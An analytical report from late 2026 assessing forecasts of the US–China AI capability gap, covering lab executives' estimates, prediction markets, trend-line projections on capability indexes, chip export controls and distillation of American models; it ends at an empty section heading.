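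Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who had become Tencent's chief AI scientist, thought a Chinese company could be the world's leading AI company in three to five years. Chinese companies had risen quickly to the top in electric vehicles and advanced manufacturing. But he said China would need better chipmaking, wider use of AI by businesses and more investment in basic research. Better chipmaking is especially hard because China does not make its own extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Yao also thought Chinese researchers were good at getting the most out of a few chips but lacked "a risk-taking spirit to define the next paradigm".

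Yao's view contradicts the 20% estimate less than it seems to, because he gave no probability and an event with a one-in-five chance could still happen.

Companies usually have a reason to praise the models they sell, so their admissions of weakness deserve some weight. But these speakers also had a reason to stress the chip shortage. Beijing was then urging some companies to pause purchases of Nvidia's H200, and a laboratory that wanted those chips would naturally emphasise its need for them.

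### How serving customers squeezes research

Lin's explanation was that OpenAI and others were putting huge resources into next-generation research, while in China daily demand "already takes up the vast majority of our compute".

This division makes the gap in research compute larger than the gap in total compute. Suppose an American laboratory has ten times as much compute as a Chinese one and uses 60% of it for research. If the Chinese laboratory needs 80% of its compute for customers, it has 20% left for research, and the American laboratory has 30 times as much research compute. The percentages are invented, but OpenAI did use most of its compute for research in 2024.

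A successful model can make the problem worse, because serving new users takes chips that researchers would otherwise use for experiments. A company can limit this by turning customers away, as Moonshot did after launching Kimi K3. Publishing a model's parameters also reduces some of the demand on the company's chips, but it brings in little revenue to pay for more compute.

Lin's argument better explains why China might never take the lead than why it would fall further behind. A shortage of research compute hurts a laboratory most when it tries to lead, because it then has to try many ideas that fail. A follower can concentrate on methods that have already worked for someone else. China could therefore stay a few months behind for years, which is consistent with both the 20% forecast and the measurements so far.

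His ratio is harder to reconcile with those measurements. If costs follow Amodei's trend, a tenfold shortage implies a lag of about 20 months, and a hundredfold shortage implies about 40 months. Both are longer than any lag Epoch AI has measured.

### Too gloomy, or too early to tell?

No Chinese company took the lead in 2026, but this is only weak evidence for the pessimists. Spread evenly over five years, a 20% chance of overtaking is about 4% a year, and a 50% chance is about 13% a year. Someone who gave a 20% chance would therefore have been 96% confident of no overtaking in the first year, and someone who gave 50% would have been 87% confident.

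The shorter lag is also weak evidence against these forecasts. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came within about six months of the frontier, but the speakers had predicted who would lead, not how close the followers would be. The lag was even shorter in July 2025, before it doubled. Bloomberg Intelligence's score gap of about 3% in October, the lowest on record according to China Daily, seems to be stronger evidence against the January forecast. But the US still led, and its lead was far larger a month later on GDPx, a much harder test.

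Tang's warning has fared worse, at least for public models. The lag grew in the six months before he spoke and shrank in the six months after. But he was talking about unreleased models, which are difficult to check. If American companies always waited six weeks to release a model, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, the true gap would be longer than the public one but would not be growing. It would widen only if American companies held models back for longer and longer, or if Chinese companies began releasing theirs sooner after training. Testing this would require knowing when laboratories in both countries finished their models.

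### DeepSeek's estimates, from two months to 18

In July 2024, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said bans on advanced chips were his company's main problem. Two years later, Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* that Liang thought China was six to 18 months behind the US, mainly because of limited compute and not a lack of talent. The report appeared on 24 July 2026, eight days after Kimi K3's release, when some Americans were saying the gap was down to weeks.

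The low end of Liang's range is close to the lag measured that month, but the high end is longer than any lag Epoch AI found between 2023 and 2025. The high end might still be right for some abilities, since Chinese models do much better in mathematics than in cyber tasks.

DeepSeek was more positive about its own work. Its view of V4 Pro in spring 2026 implied that the model was only two or three months behind, compared with about eight months in CAISI's tests. By October, DeepSeek researchers estimated that they were three to six months behind the best American models. That estimate is closer to Kimi K3's lag in July than either of the company's other figures is.

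### Late flagships in November 2026

Reuters reported on 26 November that Z.ai had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5. In The Business Times's version of the report, one person familiar with the matter partly blamed American companies' safeguards against distillation. Z.ai had then hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but the same person said that the new US rule on overseas data centres could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

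That rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can hardly explain why a model due that month was already late, though it is more relevant to what happens next.

Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November instead. Z.ai says a new design lets this 750-billion-parameter model match models with two to three trillion. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion, performed only as well as American models from February and March 2026. If GLM-5.4 is exactly as good as Kimi K3, it was about nine months behind American models at release.

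Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas compute. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) lists Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. Kimi K4 would normally follow around January 2027, but a 12-month interval would delay it to around the middle of that year.

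More time between releases raises the average lag even if each new model is as competitive as the last. If every major release starts five months behind the frontier, the lag averages eight months when releases are six months apart. When they are 12 months apart, it averages 11 months and reaches 17 just before the next release. Updates such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October, and strong models from other Chinese companies would make the real increase smaller. The other companies' models are less dependable, though, if the same restrictions slow several companies at once.

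### What losing overseas data centres could do

KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) puts the rule's threshold at the power of about 330 Nvidia B200 chips, or fewer than five 72-chip racks.

Moonshot is especially exposed because it trains its models mainly on chips rented abroad. It had already cancelled a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. The Business Times gives a price of $7.72 an hour for renting one B300 chip at the end of October. At that price, $150 million would rent about 2,200 chips for a year, several times what the rule allows without a licence.

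Moonshot has been looking for capacity in Europe, but this may not get around the rule, because KIberblick describes the licence requirement as covering data centres anywhere outside the United States. Moonshot could rent smaller amounts from unconnected providers, but chips spread across providers are a poor substitute for a single cluster when training one large model.

Moonshot also plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. According to Faisal, a person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that capacity inside China could not make up the shortfall. Z.ai is further along, having partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). In April, Nathan Lambert had found that Huawei's chips were good enough only for inference. If Z.ai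 trained a strong flagship model entirely in this data centre, that would be good evidence that Chinese chips had improved, and the rule would matter less.

Suppliers and data centre operators were already adjusting in November. Nvidia asked its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The Business Times reported that Asian data centre operators were approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand, which suggests that some operators did not expect to get licences for their Chinese customers.

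Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) said the restrictions were reducing access to chips in the short term but also giving Beijing another reason to develop its own. Moonshot could therefore be right about a slow 2027 even if the rule eventually helps Chinese chipmakers.

### Where the nine-month estimate comes from

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described Chinese developers as under pressure from Washington, which was restricting their access to chips, and from American companies, which were blocking distillation. DeepSeek researchers estimated in October that the lag could grow from between three and six months to nine months if distillation stopped completely, according to KIberblick, which credits The Information. The nine-month estimate, which appeared in several news reports in late November, concerns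 only distillation. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) describes it as an internal estimate with the same condition.

Neither account includes a calculation, but their figures imply that distillation saves Chinese laboratories three to six months. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra gave estimates in July that imply six to nine months. People on both sides therefore think distillation matters, and Anthropic, which wants the government to act against it, gives the larger figure.

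The researchers made their estimate before the data-centre rule, so the figure could exceed nine months if Chinese laboratories lost both distillation and overseas chips. The two losses could also make each other worse, because a laboratory that can't train on American models' answers has to produce more of its own training data and run more of its own experiments, both of which take compute.

By early December, distillation had become harder but had not stopped. OpenAI and Anthropic stepped up their defences in September. KIberblick reports that suspicious requests now get worse answers or go to weaker models, and Chinese researchers suspect that the answers contain watermarks, hidden patterns that would identify a text's source. Anthropic also said in September that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude in suspected campaigns involving Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. It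 tied more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot.

Even so, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and a DeepSeek model released on 17 October benefited from distilling OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026). Moonshot then turned to models from Google and Meta. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* found that many other Chinese companies also turned to Google's models.

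Gemini may be a less useful source. On GDPx in November, Google's best model beat every Chinese model but scored little more than half as high as OpenAI's best. Chinese laboratories could still learn from Gemini, but perhaps not from the strongest model. Whether the researchers' condition ever applies now depends partly on how well Google protects Gemini.

### What the first half of 2027 could settle

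DeepSeek's starting figure of three to six months resembles the lag of a strong Chinese model on its release date, so the nine-month figure should also be judged by the lag on release dates. The lag between releases reached about nine months in January 2026 without any cut-off.

The scores below are what a new Chinese flagship would need on the Epoch index if the American frontier has kept rising by 14 points a year since July 2026, when Kimi K3 scored 155.5. Actual American scores should replace this assumption once they are available.

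| Release date | Score for a lag of about five months | Score for a lag of nine months |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2027 | 165 | 161 |
| 30 June 2027 | 169 | 164 |

The two columns differ by only four or five points, about the width of the 90% interval for Kimi K3's score. Results from one model could easily be inconclusive, so a second flagship or a CAISI test would help.

| Prediction or claim | Verdict in early December 2026 | What would decide it |
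|---|---|---|
| Less than a 20% chance of a Chinese company overtaking the US leaders in three to five years (Beijing speakers) | Still open | Who leads on broad tests from January 2029 to January 2031, though one outcome cannot show whether 20% was right |
| The gap may be widening because of unreleased US models (Tang) | Too vague to score | No size or date given |
| The leading AI company could be Chinese in three to five years (Yao) | Too vague to score | No probability given |
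| China is six to 18 months behind (Liang) | Partly borne out | Low end close to the measured lag in July 2026, high end too long |
| GLM-5.4 matches models with two to three trillion parameters (Z.ai) | Still open | Its score on the Epoch index compared with Kimi K3's |
| GLM-5.5 could slip to early 2027 or later (person familiar with Z.ai) | Still open | Whether Z.ai releases it by 31 December 2026 |
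| Moonshot's release interval doubles if it loses all overseas compute | Still open | Kimi K4's release date and Moonshot's access to overseas chips |
| The lag could reach nine months if distillation stops completely (DeepSeek researchers) | Still open | The lag of new Chinese flagships once Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all block distillation |

Release dates alone won't show whether the Moonshot forecast was right. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, so releasing Kimi K4 on time in January wouldn't show that Moonshot can manage without them. A release in March or April after a real loss of access would count against the forecast, because the interval would be eight or nine months rather than 12. If Moonshot keeps its access and Kimi K4 still takes until July, the delay will need another explanation, such as the safeguards against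 distillation that have already slowed the company's work.

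## Forecasting platforms, prediction markets and trend lines

Forecasting platforms give each question a probability and a deadline, so their forecasts are easier to score than most statements by officials and company heads. But few of their questions concern the US–China gap, and most of those are about whether a Chinese model will be first or close to first in Arena's user rankings. None of the questions below is about how many months behind China will be.

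The most detailed forecast of the gap itself comes from scaling01, who extended trend lines on two capability indexes in July 2026. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the lines show Chinese models reaching the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview around March 2027 but never catching up with the frontier. On the Artificial Analysis index, they show Chinese models passing American ones in late 2027.

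### What the platforms asked

The RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) and Metaculus (2025) each combine many people's probabilities into one crowd forecast. People bet play money on Manifold and real money on Polymarket (2025). A Polymarket share pays $1 if the answer is Yes, so a price of 9 cents implies a chance of about 9%.

| Question | Probability of Yes | What decides it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
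| Chinese model in Arena's overall top three within 12 months of October 2024 (RAND Forecasting Initiative) | 24% in November 2024, 30% at the close | Displayed rank of 1, 2 or 3 | Yes, on 23 January 2025 |
| Chinese model above every OpenAI model on Arena at the end of March 2025 (Metaculus) | 26% on 12 March 2025 | Arena score | No |
| "Will China have the best LLM by the end of 2025?" (Manifold) | 19% in about August 2025 | The title names no test | No on the ECI |
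| Chinese model first on Arena by the end of 2025 (Polymarket) | 0.1% in the last trades | Highest score; a tie counts | No, judging by the last trades |
| Chinese model first on Arena by 30 June 2026 (Polymarket) | 2% in mid-May 2026 | Highest score; a tie counts | No, judging by the July standings |
| "Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?" (Polymarket) | 9% in mid-May 2026 | Strictly highest score at any check before 2027 | Still open |

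The November 2024 figure comes from the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2024). Another Metaculus question, on whether a Chinese model would beat every xAI model by the same date, also resolved No.

Some of these markets are very small. According to Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, 893 people traded $338,000 on the end-of-2025 question. The end-of-2026 market had attracted only about $10,600 when its price was 9%, so a single trader could have moved the price.

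### One question scored

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with Yes counted as 1 and No as 0. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 1. RAND's crowd ended at 30% and the answer was Yes, so its score was

(0.30 − 1)² = 0.49.

An uninformed guess of 50% would have scored 0.25. The crowd's November forecast of 24% would have scored 0.58, so the forecasters later moved in the right direction but not far enough. DeepSeek's R1 decided the question by reaching third place three days after its release.

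A score of 0.49 can't show that 30% was the wrong probability, even though it looks poor. If no Chinese model had reached the top three, the same forecast would have scored 0.09. A forecaster who gives 30% to many events that each have a 30% chance will average 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09, or 0.21.

Four of the five questions in the table with a known outcome have a probability from at least two weeks before the deadline: 30%, 26%, 19% and 2%. These add up to 0.77, so the forecasters expected slightly less than one Yes among the four, and there was one. That is about what good forecasts would produce, but four questions on closely related events are too few to prove much.

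### Small differences in the rules

The outcome of a prediction market can depend on how its rules treat ties. DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025, according to The Next Web's (2026) summary of Stanford's AI Index. A market on whether a Chinese model would reach the top would resolve Yes on that result if its rules accepted ties, and No if they required a strictly higher score. Polymarket has used both rules.

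The rules of *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?* also specify Arena's text ranking with "style control" off. Style control corrects for the effect of length and formatting on people's votes. Turning it off can change the order, so a Chinese model could lead in one version of the ranking but not the other.

The same market counts a lead at any check before the deadline, so a model's first few weeks matter more. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max entered the overall ranking with 1,496 points in the week to 2 August 2026, only 13 behind the leader. Five weeks later, after many more votes, it had 1,480. A slightly stronger model with the same early luck could take the lead at one check, settling the market as Yes, and then drop back.

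A forecaster who words a prediction loosely can also change the standard when grading it. In October 2025 the State of AI Report, an annual industry review, predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard. Before the grading, its *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* said that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar" and that the result should cover broad ability. Its *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) then graded the prediction a hit because Kimi K3 had led Arena's ranking for web-page code in July.

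The grader acknowledged that Kimi K3 led on one task, not overall, and that its lead did not last. By the week ending 2 August, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had overtaken it, by 1,705 points to 1,676. By the stricter standard, the prediction would have been a miss.

### Why first place on Arena says little about months

The weekly standings below come from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a series on a Chinese technology news site.

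| Week in 2026 | Leader overall | Best Chinese model | Its rank | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6–12 July | Claude Fable 5, 1,505 | Qwen3.7 Max Preview, 1,475 | 17th | 30 |
| 27 July–2 August | Claude Fable 5, 1,509 | Qwen 3.8 Max, 1,496 | 5th | 13 |
| 31 August–6 September | Claude Fable 5, 1,507 | Kimi K3, 1,489 | 12th | 18 |
| 23–29 November | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,527 | Kimi K3, 1,488 | 22nd | 39 |

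Kimi K3's score barely changed between September and November, but the model fell ten places because American companies released more models that users liked. The gap was 39 points in both March and November, although China's lag on the ECI changed considerably between March and July.

Combining Arena scores with release dates gives an implausible estimate of China's lag. Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, still had 1,503 points in the standings for 16–22 November. No Chinese model had reached that score, which would put China more than nine months behind. But Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 also had 1,503 points, so by the same method one of the strongest models in the world would be no better than Anthropic's model from nine months earlier.

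Arena's leader may not be the most capable model either. Google held the top three places that week and OpenAI had no model in the top ten, although OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led the much harder GDPx test. People who bet on which company will top Arena are therefore largely predicting whose answers users will prefer.

### The questions that are missing

Other platforms either have similar questions or have none about the gap. Good Judgment Open (2024) asked which organisation would rank first on Arena on 14 November 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, but its recent rounds were mainly about other subjects. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers AI's long-term effects and when human-level AI might arrive, while *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers catastrophes, cybercrime and government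 restrictions. An earlier round, described in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, covered AI research and technology companies.

Manifold's question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* comes closest to a useful measure. Traders gave a 54% chance to a score between 170 and 180. American models have always held the top score on this index, but there is no matching question about the best Chinese score, so the market doesn't forecast the gap.

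Such a question would not be hard to write. It could take the best Chinese model available on 31 December 2027, as measured by the ECI, and ask how much earlier an American company first released a model at least as good. For revised scores, it could adopt the Manifold market's sensible rule of using the latest official ones. Without such questions, there is no crowd forecast to compare with the leads of months or years that analysts and executives have predicted.

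### scaling01's trend lines

scaling01 extended the trend lines through each country's record-setting models. Mythos Preview had no official ECI score, so scaling01 converted one from Anthropic's own version of the index and got 161. The Chinese line reaches that score on 7 March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced the model. The 90% range runs from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027.

This catch-up time is much longer than the six-month lag between the two trend lines, partly because Mythos Preview was unusually strong for its date. It would score about 163 on Epoch AI's later scale, while the American trend for early April was a little over 159. The frontier usually takes about three months to advance that far.

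scaling01 also projected individual companies, because one of them might be improving faster than its country's average. Moonshot's line reaches 161 on 23 December 2026 and Z.ai's on 31 December. Z.ai was gaining 16.2 points a year and Moonshot 13.8, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI and 25 for Anthropic. Without Mythos Preview, Anthropic's rate falls to 18.1, which shows how far a single model can tilt a line.

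The date ranges are too narrow. They are based on a target of exactly 161, although scaling01's 90% interval for Mythos Preview runs from 158 to 166. At 13 points a year, a target of 158 would move the central date nearly three months earlier, to December 2026, and a target of 166 would move it back to late July 2027. The range for the countries also describes only the position of the Chinese trend line, while actual models come out every few months and score above or below it.

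### How one method gives two answers

Whether two trend lines ever meet depends on their slopes. If the leader is G points ahead and gains u points a year while the follower gains c, they meet after

G / (c − u) years.

If the follower's yearly gain, c, is no larger than the leader's, u, the two trend lines never meet. With a gap of 6 points, a follower that gains 1 point a year more than the leader catches up in six years, and one that gains 4 more catches up in a year and a half. A small error in either slope can therefore change a forecast that the follower will catch up soon into one that it never will.

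For the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 used an S-shaped curve, because scores can't exceed 100 and progress has to slow near the top. On this curve, going from 90 to about 93 takes as long as going from 50 to 60. This flattening shrinks the leader's margin in points, but it doesn't make the curves cross. If both curves have the same ceiling and underlying speed, the follower always stays the same number of months behind.

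The trend lines cross because the Chinese one rises faster. The trend-line lag on that index was 2.9 months in July 2026 and has to reach zero about 16 months later, so Chinese models must improve about 18% faster than American ones (2.9 / 16 ≈ 0.18). scaling01 found that Moonshot and Z.ai still had higher peak speeds after a correction for the ceiling.

A likely reason is that the index gives heavy weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, which developers can train for directly. scaling01 also mentions a selection effect, because the two Chinese companies in the comparison were the fastest-growing ones. The analyst puts the crossing in late 2027 in one place and early 2027 in another, so even that forecast is imprecise.

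Trend lines on the ECI can also cross if the starting date is changed. The figures below use scores from Epoch AI's 1 September 2026 data and measure only from one Chinese record to Kimi K3, a cruder method than scaling01's fitted lines.

| Starting model | Chinese gain per year up to Kimi K3 | Catch-up if the US gains 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 11.9 points | Never |
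| Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 | 12.9 points | Never |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | 17.5 points | Around spring 2028 |

The period in the last row starts when China was unusually far behind and ends with its best release, so it exaggerates China's pace. The longer periods are better evidence, though they still rest on a handful of models, and they support scaling01's conclusion that no catch-up is in sight on the ECI.

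### What later models show

Epoch AI had re-estimated its scores by September, and Kimi K3's rose from scaling01's preliminary 155.5 to 157.3. It still fell between the same two American models, so its lag on release was unchanged at about five months. The next Chinese flagships did not beat it:

- Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, dated 2 August, scored 156.4 and trailed by five to six months.
- DeepSeek's updated V4 Pro, dated 13 August, scored 155.2 and trailed by six to eight months.

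American progress also paused. In mid-August, Claude Fable 5, released in June, still held the record at 162.5, about two points below the American trend line. A Chinese model needed about six more points to match Mythos Preview. At the frontier's usual 14 points a year, that would take five months from Kimi K3's release, so scaling01's dates were still plausible.

The autumn releases have no ECI scores. Alibaba's Qwen4 Max is the most promising Chinese candidate, because it entered Arena's web-page ranking in November with 1,751 points, 92 more than Kimi K3. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored slightly below Kimi K3 in Arena's overall ranking. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is late and may miss the company's projected date of 31 December. A trend line can't account for a delayed model or a new rule on overseas data centres.

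The early signs are unfavourable for the Artificial Analysis forecast. Kimi K3 had already slipped down that index by September. The index also emphasises agentic ability, and in November IT之家 reported that the best Chinese model was 18th on Arena's agent ranking, with a net improvement score of 7.3% against 27.4% for Fable 5.2. Four months of falling behind doesn't refute a forecast for late 2027, especially with two Chinese flagships delayed. However, the index changed in September, so any crossing in 2027 will be measured on a different set of tests from the one behind scaling01's trend line.

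| Forecast | Verdict in early December 2026 | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese laboratory overtakes the frontier on a major leaderboard by October 2026 (State of AI Report) | Partly borne out | First for web-page code in July, but never on a broad ranking |
| Chinese company has Arena's highest text score at some point by the end of 2026 (9% on Polymarket) | Still open | Arena's text ranking with style control off |
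| Moonshot matches Mythos Preview around 23 December 2026, Z.ai around 31 December (scaling01) | Still open | Each company's first ECI score of about 163 on the September scale |
| Some Chinese model matches Mythos Preview around 7 March 2027 (scaling01) | Still open | The release date of the first Chinese model with that score |
| Chinese models never catch up with the frontier on the ECI (scaling01) | Too vague to score | No deadline, though a Chinese record would refute it |
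| Moonshot passes Anthropic on the Artificial Analysis index in February 2027 (scaling01) | Still open | The two companies' best scores on the same version of the index |
| Chinese models pass American ones on that index in late 2027 (scaling01) | Still open | Which country's model leads at the end of 2027 |

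## Why a large chip lead did not become an equally large capability lead

Most forecasters were right that the United States would keep far more AI chips than China. They erred mainly in inferring the gap in model capability from the gap in chips. Under Amodei's cost trend, the roughly ninefold US advantage in compute should have put China 13 to 19 months behind. For most of 2026 the measured lag was five to eight months, which under the same trend corresponds to a US advantage of only two to four times.

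Part of the discrepancy comes from comparing countries, even though companies train the models. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. By the same conversion, that ratio implies a lag of seven to 11 months, which is close to Epoch AI's long-run average. But this can't fully explain the discrepancy, because Z.ai stayed about as close with far less than a third of Anthropic's spending on compute.

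The forecasts also rested on different premises, and some of these held while others failed.

| Forecast | Premise | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Secret methods keep rivals years behind | Doubtful, since several laboratories built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first |
| Xu, 2024 | Chinese laboratories have to do without Blackwell chips | Probably not, given Moonshot's reported use of them |
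| Amodei, 2025 | Washington enforces its controls well | No, though China remained short of chips |
| Heim, 2025 | One strong model takes only a small share of a country's compute | Yes |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Methods spread quickly between laboratories | Largely |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | China pools its chips | No sign of it |
| McGuire and the Institute for Progress, 2025 | China buys the American chips that Washington allows | No |

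### Copying costs less than discovery

A follower can skip many of the leader's failed experiments, even if nobody publishes the details of what worked. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months from limited public information. Epoch AI also estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computation that OpenAI used for o1, though the figure for o1 is little more than a guess.

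Epoch AI still doubts that copying methods could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. A follower has to work out the method and then spend perhaps three months on a training run, while the leader keeps improving. American laboratories can also copy Chinese methods, especially published ones, though the laboratory in front has less to learn from those behind. MiniMax and Zhipu spent much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying had not spared them most of the cost of research.

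Distillation copies what a model can do without copying its design, and the data set can be fairly small. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1 into a smaller model, according to Epoch AI, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a compute gap by "several times", enough to turn a ninefold advantage into an effective advantage of two to four times. It also warns that the savings vary greatly from test to test, and that a model still needs large-scale practice by trial and error to reason well across many kinds of task.

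Evidence that Chinese companies distil on a large scale grew much stronger in autumn 2026. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement", CyberScoop reported. They also concluded that it had narrowed the performance gap and cut research and computing costs, according to ExecutiveGov. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless".

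Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found increasingly sophisticated methods of training Chinese models on American models' output, partly to offset the shortage of chips. Because the evidence comes from Chinese sources, the finding is harder to dismiss as an American accusation.

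*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, collects Anthropic's figures up to June 2026. Anthropic attributed at least 28.8 million exchanges with Claude to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within a day.

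These figures show that distillation is common, but not how much it helped. SCSP itself notes that benchmark scores can't separate Chinese engineering gains from copied ones. The timing is evidence against distillation explaining most of the catching up. On SCSP's reading of the Epoch index, the score gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025. The agencies trace the campaigns back only to late 2024, after most of that narrowing. The gap then grew to about 9 points by November 2025, while the campaigns were under way. Laboratories may have used smaller amounts of American output earlier without anyone noticing, though.

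The counts don't correspond to the quality of the models either. Anthropic detected about 0.5% as many exchanges by DeepSeek as by Alibaba, yet the two companies' summer flagship models were only about a point apart on the Epoch index. The counts are minimums, though, and come from one American company. According to Just Security, OpenAI has told Congress that DeepSeek employees found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

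The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a more direct clue. In the July cyber tests, the leading US models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in none. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so any data a rival collected from Claude would contain few answers to them. A model trained on that data should be strong in general but weak at advanced hacking, as Kimi K3 was.

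But Chinese models show similar weaknesses on tasks where safety filters have little to block. DeepSeek V4 Pro was far behind at rewriting programs in another programming language and at solving abstract puzzles. Chinese models may simply do worse on hard and unfamiliar tasks of any kind.

In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) argues that Washington overrates distillation. He attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, and calls Moonshot's work on swarms of cooperating agents homegrown. He expects that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) likewise treats distillation as a real problem but credits Chinese laboratories with their own fundamental capability.

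Cheap copying counts most heavily against Aschenbrenner's forecast, because a laboratory can keep its methods secret and still let others copy much of what its model can do by selling access to it. *AI 2027* holds up better because it assumed that methods would spread. Anthropic's scenario for a lead of 12 to 24 months requires all American companies with equally good leading models to block distillation, since one company cannot create that lead if a rival leaves its own model open to copying.

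### Getting more from each chip

The best-documented Chinese savings in compute involve attention, the part of a language model that compares each piece of text with the others. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Chinese laboratories reduced this work by concentrating the comparisons on the most relevant pieces. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group said this reduced the complexity of the calculations by an order of magnitude. He thought Chinese researchers found the method because they had too little compute to waste, while American laboratories at first used more chips.

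Cutting the computation used for attention tenfold reduces a model's total computation by much less. If attention takes up half of the total, the reduction is 45%, which is like having 1.8 times as many chips. The benefit is larger for long documents and smaller for short questions.

Such savings shorten the lag only until American laboratories copy them. Epoch AI notes that some inventions help large training runs more than small ones. Those inventions favour whoever has the most chips.

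Kimi K3 is a poor example of efficiency. scaling01 infers from a remark by the head of the coding company Cursor that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 have around 1.5 trillion parameters, a little over half as many as Kimi K3. If those sizes are right, Moonshot caught up partly by building a bigger model. Kimi K3 also needs more reasoning than the American models to reach its answers.

Customers pay less for Chinese models. Larridin, a company that measures how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6 handled about 75% of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost of American models. But prices also reflect profit margins, and a model that is cheap to run may still have been expensive to develop. Distillation can also look like efficiency to outsiders. The September advisory claimed that distillation had allowed DeepSeek to understate its training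 cost, which DeepSeek put at $5.6 million.

This explanation mostly weakens forecasts that convert a ratio of chips directly into months of lag. For example, Lin Junyang estimated that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much compute, but we can infer little about the lag from that without an estimate of how well each side uses its compute. The explanation does not support Huang's claim that China was "nanoseconds behind", because China's efficiency gains were never large enough to put a Chinese model first on the Epoch index.

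### Leaks in the controls

If China got chips that the forecasters assumed it would not have, a short lag is a poor test of their reasoning. In spring 2025, Heim wrote in RAND's article that chips suited to running models had kept reaching China while US officials took months to act. He summed up the government's record as "too little, too late". But he also argued that controls had slowed China substantially.

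The Institute for Progress's ratios of US to Chinese new compute in 2026, 31 without smuggling and about 11 with it, give a rough idea of how much smuggling matters. If those ratios lasted long enough to apply to each country's total stock, the same conversion would put China 20 to 30 months behind without smuggling and 14 to 21 months behind with it, so smuggling would shorten China's lag by six to nine months.

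Leaks can matter more for a single company than for China as a whole. A few laboratories can rent most of the overseas capacity open to Chinese customers, as Moonshot has done for its training, and come much closer to an American rival than the national totals suggest. If a model trained entirely on Chinese chips matched Kimi K3, that would show the leaks were not essential.

This explanation excuses Amodei's forecast the most, because he had said that only well-enforced controls would keep China from getting millions of chips. It excuses Xu's less, since he never made enforcement a condition. It is also a weaker excuse for forecasts written after early 2025, because the leaks were public knowledge by then. The Institute for Progress even included smuggling in its scenarios.

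### An effect that has not arrived yet

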